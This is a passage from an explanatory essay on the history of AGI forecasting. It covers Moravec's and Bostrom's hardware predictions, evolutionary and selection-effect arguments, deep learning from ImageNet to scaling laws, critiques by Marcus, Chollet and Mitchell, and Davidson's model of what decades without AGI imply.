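| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
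| 1980s (*Mind Children*) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998, repeated in 2004 | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's date slipped by about 36 to 46 years between his 1974 forecast and *Mind Children*, partly because he gave up on a crash programme and began to ask when ordinary researchers could afford the machine. The 1976 forecast was also wrong about prices, implying that a processor roughly as powerful as a PDP-10 would cost about a dollar by 1986. By Moravec's later account, a workstation of that power cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s. After *Mind Children*, the date hardly moved, even though he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, because computers were getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

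His forecasts of what robots would do changed more over time. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make reptile-like perception and movement possible. In 1998 he expected robots to match a lizard by 2010. In 2004 he equated the computing power of his company's self-navigating vehicles, about a billion operations a second, with that of a guppy's brain.

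### Bostrom's forecast and when the hardware arrived

In 1998, Bostrom argued that machines much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field would exist "within the first third of the next century", or by about 2033. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach Moravec's figure of 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and his own figure of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI laboratories might have to wait up to ten years longer for such machines. For the software, he made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012.

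His hardware dates were accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Moravec's date for cheap hardware also held up. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a gaming graphics card that can do about 10^14 simple arithmetic operations a second. Its list price of about $2,000 is roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, not including the computer it has to be installed in.

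Human-level AI did not arrive with Blue Gene/L. Bostrom noted in 2005 that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. In 2008 he explained that he had meant only to outline the case for an early date, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He had argued in the original paper that AI's past failures were little guide to its future, because they were caused by computers stuck at a million operations a second, and that limit was gone. This argument holds if slow hardware was the only cause, but if ideas were missing too, faster computers would remove only one of the causes.

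Blue Gene/L was not a fair test of Moravec's view, however. He had predicted in 1998 that the first computers as powerful as a brain would be used for physics, because nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. When a commentator asked why no one would spend $20 million to find out whether AI was possible, he answered that it would cost at least hundreds of millions and that funders saw too little prospect of a return.

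The hardware forecasts also left out the computing power needed to find the right program. A computer as fast as a brain can run a program that does what the brain does, but finding that program may take many attempts, each of which uses computing power.

### The argument from evolution

Human intelligence evolved without any understanding behind the process, and Moravec took this as strong evidence that engineers could produce it too. In 1976 he pointed out that fairly high intelligence had evolved several times. In one film, an octopus that could see a lobster in a corked bowl repeatedly probed the bowl and retreated to its den, then came out, held the bowl with three tentacles and pulled out the cork with another. Yet the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had only a primitive net of nerves. Crows and elephants also solve difficult problems, and their brains have long evolved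 separately from ours. Moravec told Hanson that natural intelligence took at most about 10^18 "survival experiments" to evolve, including all the failures.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so human engineers should solve it before long by their own methods. This requires a further assumption about how good engineers are compared with evolution, which needs separate evidence. In the second, engineers would repeat evolution on a computer by making many random variants of a program, keeping the best and varying those again.

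Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to repeat evolution. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they have 10^24 neurons, and other animals might raise the total to 10^25. The simplest useful model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than real time, so the computer needs 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations a second.

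The answer depends greatly on how detailed the neuron model is, and Shulman and Bostrom give a range from 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second. (Their stated inputs give about 10^34 at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10^16. Ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would only bring the supercomputer to about 10^31.

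Engineers could search more efficiently than evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of natural selection was for traits such as resistance to parasites, mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, and animals that grew up quickly were often favoured over animals that learned well. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25, and they know of no good way to tell which. The calculation therefore gives no date, but it does show that a blind search may need vastly more computing power than one brain has.

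### The selection effect

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that our existence doesn't show this, because intelligent beings will find that evolution produced them whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, since nobody exists to report the failures on planets where intelligence didn't evolve. Moravec's 10^18 experiments may leave out all the unsuccessful ones on other planets.

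How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy about how to reason from one's own existence. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolves easily, there are many more observers like us, so the rule makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely, almost regardless of what biologists find. It also implies that anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain of it. Many people will reasonably hesitate to base a conclusion about AI on a rule with these consequences.

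Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If only intelligent beings count as observers, all of them live where evolution produced intelligence, so we cannot infer from our own existence how hard that was. Other facts about life on Earth can still help, because observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors but need not find clever animals in other lineages. Octopuses, crows and elephants became clever separately, so getting from the first nervous systems to animals like these was probably not very hard.

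Extraordinary luck could still have played a part in several ways. All of these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, and the early neuron may have been a very lucky design. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, just as chess programs can't be extended to other subjects. And no other species has independently reached the human level, though this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, since the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many large animals to extinction.

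The timing of human evolution gives another clue, according to an argument by the physicist Brandon Carter that Hanson developed. Imagine that people have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and that we hear only from those who succeed. They will report similar times for a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years, because they were lucky enough to open both within the hour. Similarly, the timing of our evolution can't show how hard each difficult step was. It can give some evidence of how many there were, because many difficult steps would usually use up nearly all the available time.

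If evolving intelligence takes n very hard steps, the chance of finishing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. On the estimate Hanson used, Earth has about 1.1 billion years of habitability left out of roughly 5.5 billion, so humans appeared when about 80% of the time had passed. Of all the planets where intelligence evolves, the share that finish this early is 0.8^n. That share is 51% with three hard steps, 21% with seven, and about 1% with 20, which practically rules out hundreds of hard steps. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

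Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but doesn't defeat it. Their evidence is most reassuring about the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that matters most to someone designing an artificial mind. But even if evolution could easily get from an early nervous system to a human brain, that search took enormous numbers of animals and more than 500 million years, and engineers would still need a much faster one.

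## What deep learning solved and what critics said was missing, 2012 to 2021

Evolution searches by keeping random changes that help. Since the 1980s, engineers have had a much faster way to search for a good neural network, which is to calculate whether to raise or lower each weight. For decades this method worked poorly on networks with many layers, but in 2012 it produced a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than any earlier one. The approach, called deep learning because of the many layers, soon became the main method in speech recognition and machine translation as well.

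### How a network learns

Suppose a unit receives two numbers, 0.9 and 0.1, and its weights are 0.5 and −0.3. Its output is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.42. If the right answer is 1, the unit is off by 0.58. A common measure of error is the square of this difference, about 0.34 here.

Raising either weight would reduce the error, but raising the first would help nine times as much because its input is nine times as large. The training program therefore raises the first weight nine times as much as the second, bringing them to 0.604 and −0.288. The output rises to about 0.52 and the error falls to about 0.24. The program takes small steps because a change that helps with one example may hurt with another.

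In a network with several layers, each unit also applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum before passing it on, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this step, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

A weight in an early layer affects the answer only through the layers after it, which makes its share of the error harder to calculate. The standard method, backpropagation, starts with the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, using the results for each layer to calculate those for the layer before. One run forwards and one backwards are enough to calculate every weight's share for a picture, whereas testing the weights one at a time in a network with 60 million of them would take 60 million runs.

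### The ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs from the web, which paid workers labelled online. Most earlier collections contained tens of thousands of labelled images. An annual competition used about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories for training. Each program could make five guesses about a new picture, and it made an error if none was right.

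*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the program that won the 2012 ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet images. A single network trained only on the competition's images had an error rate of 18.2%, so the basic design accounts for about three quarters of the lead.

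The network had 650,000 units, 60 million parameters and eight layers of weights. The first five layers were convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from a small patch, and units across the whole picture share the same weights, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognised anywhere. The first layer detected 96 patterns, each 11 pixels square in three colours, using only about 35,000 weights. It would have needed about 44 billion if each unit had a separate weight for every number in the picture. The network learned these patterns in training, without anyone choosing them, and they became detectors for edges and stripes at various angles and for blobs of colour.

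A network with 60 million parameters can memorise many of its training pictures instead of learning what they have in common. To prevent this, the researchers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures and varied the colour and intensity of the light, since lighting doesn't change what an object is. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers for each example, so that no unit could rely on particular others. Training took about 90 passes through the pictures, over five to six days, on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

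By 2015, larger networks and better hardware had cut the error rate by another factor of three, bringing it close to the human rate on still photographs.

### The same pictures, processed differently

Better cameras do not explain this success. Before using each photograph, the researchers shrank it to 256 by 256 points, or about 65,000 in total. That is less than a tenth of the million-point picture in Moravec's 1976 calculation. The smaller pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects, so the hard part of this task had been working out what the pictures showed.

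The result also helps settle the dispute between McCarthy and Moravec about slow computers. The finished network needs about 700 million multiplications to process a picture, calculated from the sizes of its layers. A 1-MIPS computer of the 1970s could have done them in about 12 minutes, given enough memory, so McCarthy was right that a slow machine could in principle recognise a picture's contents overnight. But training meant processing about 108 million pictures, and the backward run takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Finding the weights at the same speed would have taken more than 7,000 years, so Moravec was right that researchers needed much faster machines to discover such a program.

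In a prologue to a 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers assumed that people had to design such systems by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues blame the disappointments of the 1980s on too little labelled data and far too little computation, and they call the ImageNet collection "the essential missing ingredient".

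This weakens the explanation that computer vision had lacked a fundamental idea, since backpropagation was more than 20 years old. But smaller ideas mattered too. In a test on a smaller network, units that replaced negative numbers with zero made training six times faster than an older type of unit did. The researchers wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older type. Compute, data and training methods had all improved, and the 2012 result doesn't show which mattered most.

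### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but later the program stops improving, and a general method that uses much more computation overtakes it. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computers get cheaper.

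His examples include chess, where deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once programmed computers to find edges and cylinders, as Papert's group did in 1966, but later neural networks learned which features to detect.

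Computers took 20 years longer to master Go than chess. The successful Go programs combined search with learning, playing against themselves to learn how promising each position was. This was a new way to deal with the combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon's programs had also needed a way to choose which options to explore, but they relied on rules of thumb that people supplied.

Sutton's account fits Cyc well, but he understates how much knowledge people need to build in. Deep Blue used chess-specific rules as well as search. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem of recognising objects, so their network needed "lots of prior knowledge". Convolution supplied some of it by building in the assumptions that nearby points in an image are related and that the same patterns can occur anywhere. Sutton acknowledges that convolution is one of the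 few such ideas modern vision networks still use, but people had to discover that these assumptions help and that others do harm.

The lesson is also easier to apply in hindsight. A researcher who tried to follow it in 1985 by training a large network would have waited more than 20 years for a fast enough computer and enough pictures.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, researchers measured how much a larger network helps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. With enough data and training, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N:

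L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For 100 million parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.8, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 6%. For a billion parameters, the loss is 2.4 and the probability is about 9%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar formulas for data and compute. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly. These results were good evidence that existing methods would keep improving with scale, and the team recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Other researchers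 refined the advice in 2022.

Nobody has fully explained why loss falls in the pattern these formulas describe. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls the reason unclear. Kaplan and colleagues expected the pattern to break down by about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, because two of their formulas contradict each other beyond that point.

A more serious objection is that loss measures how well a model predicts text, the task it was trained on, not how general its abilities are. The formula can predict the loss of a model ten times larger, but not whether that model could do algebra or plan a journey. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful language tasks. They found that models with a lower loss on web pages also predicted books and Wikipedia articles better, but that still only shows they are better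 at predicting text.

They also suggested that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, and larger models did later learn to do many tasks without separate training for each. The objection was therefore wrong if it meant that scaling would improve only prediction, but the formula still cannot be used to determine what loss, if any, would amount to general intelligence.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

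A network can do well on its training objective without learning what its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network trained on them did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

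Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. Training didn't favor shape, because position worked equally well on the training pictures. Counting white pixels also worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test with similar pictures can't show which rule the network learned, so the tester has to change one feature and keep the others the same.

Shortcuts also appear in practical systems. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on images from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, partly from metal markers, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

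These failures came from how the networks interpreted the pictures, since every picture showed the shape of the star or moon. More data of the same kind would not necessarily help. If most photographs of cows show grass, training on a million more of them will still reward a network for relying on the grass. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large collections contain such patterns, so designers must still make assumptions about what a network should learn. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used the position of the stars and moons, because its design treats all positions alike. The need for such assumptions is another limit on Sutton's advice to leave everything to learning.

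### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, gave ten reasons for concern about deep learning in *Deep Learning* (2018) and argued that researchers would have to supplement it with other techniques to reach AGI. According to *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), his concerns included that deep learning needs large amounts of data, struggles with open-ended inference, makes poor use of prior knowledge, and fails to distinguish causation from correlation. He recommended more work on learning without labelled examples, on programs that manipulate symbols, and on combining symbols with neural networks.

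Learning without labelled examples soon became the basis of large language models. The next word in a text serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Marcus's recommendation to use symbols is harder to judge, because many language models can now use ordinary programs to calculate or check an answer, but the networks themselves are not built from rules that people wrote.

Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, from 2022, made a similar case with newer examples. It mainly argued that AI remained unreliable in unusual situations. GPT-3 struggled with basic arithmetic, and when researchers asked an image generator for a horse riding an astronaut, it drew astronauts riding horses. Later systems can handle both, but this doesn't answer the argument, because a system can learn to handle well-known failures and still fail in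 new ways. The article also predicted a winter of deflated expectations, which had not come by October 2026.

### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the field was measuring the wrong thing. He wanted to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills rather than skill at a task, on the grounds that developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. To compare two systems, one has to consider how wide a range of tasks they can learn, how different the new tasks are from what they already know, and how much built-in knowledge and experience they need. If one program learns to play chess well from 100 games and another needs 10 million to reach the same level, the first is more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal.

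Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid in each pair might show green outlines on a black background. In the second grid, yellow fills every closed outline, but outlines with a gap stay empty. The new grid has outlines of different shapes and sizes, two of them with gaps. Most people would see what to do after two or three pairs.

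Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles should not help much with new ones. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea that the world contains separate objects. He wanted people and machines to start with roughly the same knowledge, so that the comparison would be fairer than one based on a test of history or law.

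*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles may measure skill at one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

AI systems struggled with the original puzzles for several years, but models trained to reason step by step now solve nearly all of them, and newer versions have replaced them as the harder test. This doesn't settle whether the models learn efficiently in Chollet's sense, because developers can improve a model's skill at ARC too, through practice on similar puzzles or a great deal of computation. *PotARCin* (2026) therefore uses the original puzzles to test whether a model that gets the right answer has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related problems. Geirhos and colleagues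 raised the same question in a simpler form with their stars and moons.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in 2021 that AI researchers keep making overconfident forecasts because of four mistaken assumptions.

One assumption is that progress on a narrow task is progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Journalists called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson in similar terms, and others called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence.

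Of Mitchell's examples, GPT-3 was a step towards broader abilities and Deep Blue was not. Deep Blue's chess rules were of no use in other subjects, while GPT-3's successors, which came largely from enlarging the same kind of model and training it further, can do a much wider range of tasks. This doesn't show whether the same approach will produce AGI, which was Stuart Dreyfus's point about the monkey.

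Mitchell also criticised the assumption that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. She listed making sense of what we see, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the hardest challenges for machines. She was responding to claims such as Herbert Simon's that everything interesting in thought takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time you need to recognise your mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, had written that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

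Conversation soon stopped being a good example, since language models can now discuss almost any subject at length. They can also describe most ordinary photographs. Walking through a crowd requires a robot, and robots have improved more slowly. Mitchell's point, like Moravec's paradox, is a useful warning, but it doesn't always hold.

Mitchell next criticized misleading names. In 1976 Drew McDermott had complained about "wishful mnemonics", labels such as "UNDERSTAND" that programmers gave to parts of their programs. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell found the same habit in IBM's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's medical texts in seconds, and in the names of benchmarks. Tests of "question answering" and "reading comprehension" covered only limited versions of those skills,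 and programs could often pass them by using shortcuts. Yet when programs beat human scores on these tests, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

This criticism has held up best. Later models can answer questions about unfamiliar documents, but they gained this ability years after the headlines, so the early scores were misleading. Mitchell also argued that a machine that had really learned something should be able to use it in other contexts, and that machines often could not. This second criticism is less true of language models, which can apply much of what they learn to new tasks without separate training, though not reliably.

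Mitchell's last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Newell and Simon had proposed that the ability to manipulate symbols is enough for general intelligence, and supporters of neural networks also gave the body little importance. Geoffrey Hinton expected that understanding documents at a human level would take networks with trillions of connections, and was sure hardware engineers would provide them. Mitchell cited evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thought depends heavily on the body. For example, people use many physical metaphors for abstract ideas, and the brain circuits for thinking are extensively connected to those for sensing and moving.

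*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she said it was a mistake to believe that machines could extract common sense from data without much interaction with the world. She also added a fifth fallacy, the belief that intelligence can exist in a pure form, apart from the needs and goals of a particular kind of creature.

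Language models are strong evidence against the more specific conclusion, since they have learned a great deal of common sense mainly from text. The psychological evidence may still hold for people, because the text came from writers who had bodies. A model can learn from descriptions of spilled coffee that a full cup must stay upright, but it has much less text to learn from about how tightly to hold the cup.

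## What a long run of failure implies about the future

Mitchell blamed overconfident forecasts on mistaken ideas about intelligence. Since about 2012, other researchers have studied the forecasts themselves and asked what decades without AGI imply about the decades ahead. They use the predicted dates that passed without AGI to judge how far to trust people who predict it, and the failure to build AGI since 1956 to estimate how hard it is to build.

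### The collected predictions

The best-known collection of predictions began when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather them, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions that gave a date.

The most common prediction, from both experts and non-experts, was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts disagreed considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. This suggests that knowing a lot about AI did not help people predict when it would arrive. Expertise helps most when people can make many predictions and soon learn which were right, as weather forecasters do, but someone who predicts AGI in 20 years has to wait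 20 years to find out.

However, a prediction can look like the failed ones and still be true. If people say every year that AGI is 20 years away and it arrives in 2050, the prediction made in 2030 will be right even though every earlier one was wrong. The most common prediction, made in 2012, would put AGI between 2027 and 2037, so it is too early to judge.

The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. AI Impacts, a research group that later modified the data, counts only six predictions from before 1980. It found that people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, and that AGI researchers seem more optimistic than other AI researchers. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from people Alexander Kruel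 interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The data therefore can't show that every generation of experts thought AGI was 20 years away.

In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists. It gives a better idea of ordinary opinion at the time than the best-known forecasts, which were less cautious. The 42% who expected to wait more than 50 years may still be right, since the 50 years ended only in 2022. Most of the others were too optimistic, but we don't know how sure they were, because they apparently weren't asked. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted all 67 answers as a single prediction in their collection.

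AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how long they predicted AGI would take. This is evidence against the popular suspicion that people predict AGI will arrive just before they expect to die, because older people would then predict shorter waits.

Counting predicted dates also gives a guess the same weight as a careful argument. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) instead examines five well-known predictions one by one, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's criticism.

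### How many times experts were wrong

In the history of AI, Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to about 1973, when leading researchers widely expected human-level machines within decades. Afterwards few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how wrong the early forecasts had been. His account therefore gives less support than one might expect to the common argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has gone through repeated cycles of hype.

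The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems for business, and some of these worked. One called R1, which configured orders for new computers, was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The boom's collapse shows that investors expected too much of expert systems, not that experts had again predicted AGI too early. It is hard to know what typical researchers expected at the time, because Muehlhauser knows of no survey on the subject between 1972 and 2005.

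The record up to the 1990s contains one clear case in which the field's leaders were wrong about AGI. That is a reason for caution, but one case can't establish how often such forecasts fail.

In about 2012, the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, rather than when they would reach it. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, and most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

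Hanson's method is attractive because people know more about their own field's past than about the future of AI as a whole. But he asked only a few people, and nobody had a reliable way to measure the distance to human-level ability. His estimate also assumes that progress continues at the same rate. A researcher in object recognition who gave the typical answer in 2011 would have expected to wait centuries, yet by 2015 programs were close to the human error rate on still photographs.

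### How reliable long-range forecasts are

The accuracy of long-range forecasts on other subjects might show how much to trust forecasts of AGI. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are, but found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it isn't clear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count. Simon's forecast that machines would handle the full range of human problems can't be checked either, because it had no date.

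Forecasters also rarely state how confident they are. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is an excellent result if they were 50% confident in each and a bad one if they were 90% confident. A forecaster can also get a good record by choosing easy questions, so a fair test needs a comparison, such as ordinary educated people's answers to the same questions. Armstrong and Sotala did a rough version of this when they compared experts with non-experts. Forecasters in even the most prominent long-range studies that Muehlhauser found had little reason to be careful, because as far as he could tell, neither the people who ran the studies nor their funders ever checked the results.

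The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems when he asked experts to forecast politics and economics. Most of the forecasts he called long-term in his 2005 results covered only three to five years, though people sometimes cite his work as showing that expert forecasts are little better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser also found that accuracy fell less over those three to five years than he had assumed.

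Shorter-term forecasts of AI progress don't show a general bias towards optimism. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) analysed a contest with cash prizes on the forecasting website Metaculus, in which 69 of 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. It found no overall bias, though forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of the forecasts were better than treating every possible answer as equally likely, which is a low standard.

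None of these questions was about AGI, and Prieto compared periods of under a year with periods of about two years. The results still show that people who follow AI closely can underestimate what the next systems will do.

### Treating each year as a trial

Davidson used only the record of attempts, not forecasters' opinions. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much effort people had put into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. He asked what chance this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

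He starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose you know nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before any sunrises were observed, every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same rule, after 64 years without AGI, the chance of another year without it is 65/66, so the chance of AGI next year is 1/66.

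Laplace's rule gives implausible results for a difficult project. If each year counts as a trial, it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year chance also depends on the length of a trial, and is 99% if each trial lasts a month and 83% if each lasts two years.

Davidson therefore chose a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success one would have given to the first year of trying. If this probability is f, the model starts as if one had already seen one success and b = 1/f − 1 failures, which Davidson calls virtual observations. An f of 1/300 gives one virtual success and 299 virtual failures.

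After n real failures, there is one success among 1 + b + n observations, so the chance of success next year is 1/(1 + b + n). The chance of failure next year is (b + n)/(b + n + 1), the chance of failure again the year after is (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2), and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of failing in all of the next m years is therefore (b + n)/(b + n + m), and the chance of at least one success is:

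m / (b + n + m)

From 1956 to the end of 2020 there were 64 failures, and 2036 was 16 years away. Laplace's rule, with f = 1/2 and b = 1, gives 16/(1 + 64 + 16) = 16/81, or about 20%. With f = 1/300, the chance is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4%. The table also shows the chance for the ten years after 2026, assuming nobody has built AGI by then.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2020, as seen from 1956 | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036, after 70 failures |
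|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 98% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 12% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

### How much the failures matter

The more surprising a failure is, the more it should change your mind. Someone who used Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 94% chance (16/17) of arriving within 16 years. After the 64 failures, the same rule gives a 20% chance for the next 16 years. Someone who started with f = 1/300 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance (16/315) in 1956, and the failures would lower that only to 4.2%.

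Davidson argues that the long run of failures is a good reason to reject very confident forecasts of early success, but can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 as low as 1%. In his model, a number that low comes mainly from a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take many centuries. This is his main answer to people who think AGI must be far away because researchers have tried for so long.

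A sceptic might reply that the count should begin thousands of years earlier, because people have tried to automate work since ancient times. If every year since 5000 BC counts equally, the chance for f = 1/300 falls to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted each year by measures such as population or economic growth, the years before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

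There is also a case for counting failures from a later date. If early computers were far too weak for AGI, as Moravec thought, then the failures before about 2000 are little evidence of what researchers can do with better machines. With f = 1/100, starting the count in 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2020, from 9% to 12%.

The chance also falls more slowly with more virtual successes, because their number represents how sure one was of the initial estimate. With f = 1/100 and one virtual success, 50 failures reduce the chance of success next year to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, the chance falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson prefers a number between a half and one. For f = 1/300, using a half instead of one reduces the chance of success by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

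### Choosing the first-trial probability

The result depends mostly on f, which Davidson estimated from the history of other projects. He gave most weight to technologies that were ambitious but feasible and that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to f = 1/300.

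He compared this with three other groups of cases:

- **Inventions that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two, and AGI can't be more likely in a given year than any invention of this kind. This implies that f is less than 1/130.
- **Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.** If each had a high chance of success, the model would imply an unrealistic number of major inventions in the next decade. This suggests that f is less than 1/100.
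- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** An unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. The data are better than for the other groups, but proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

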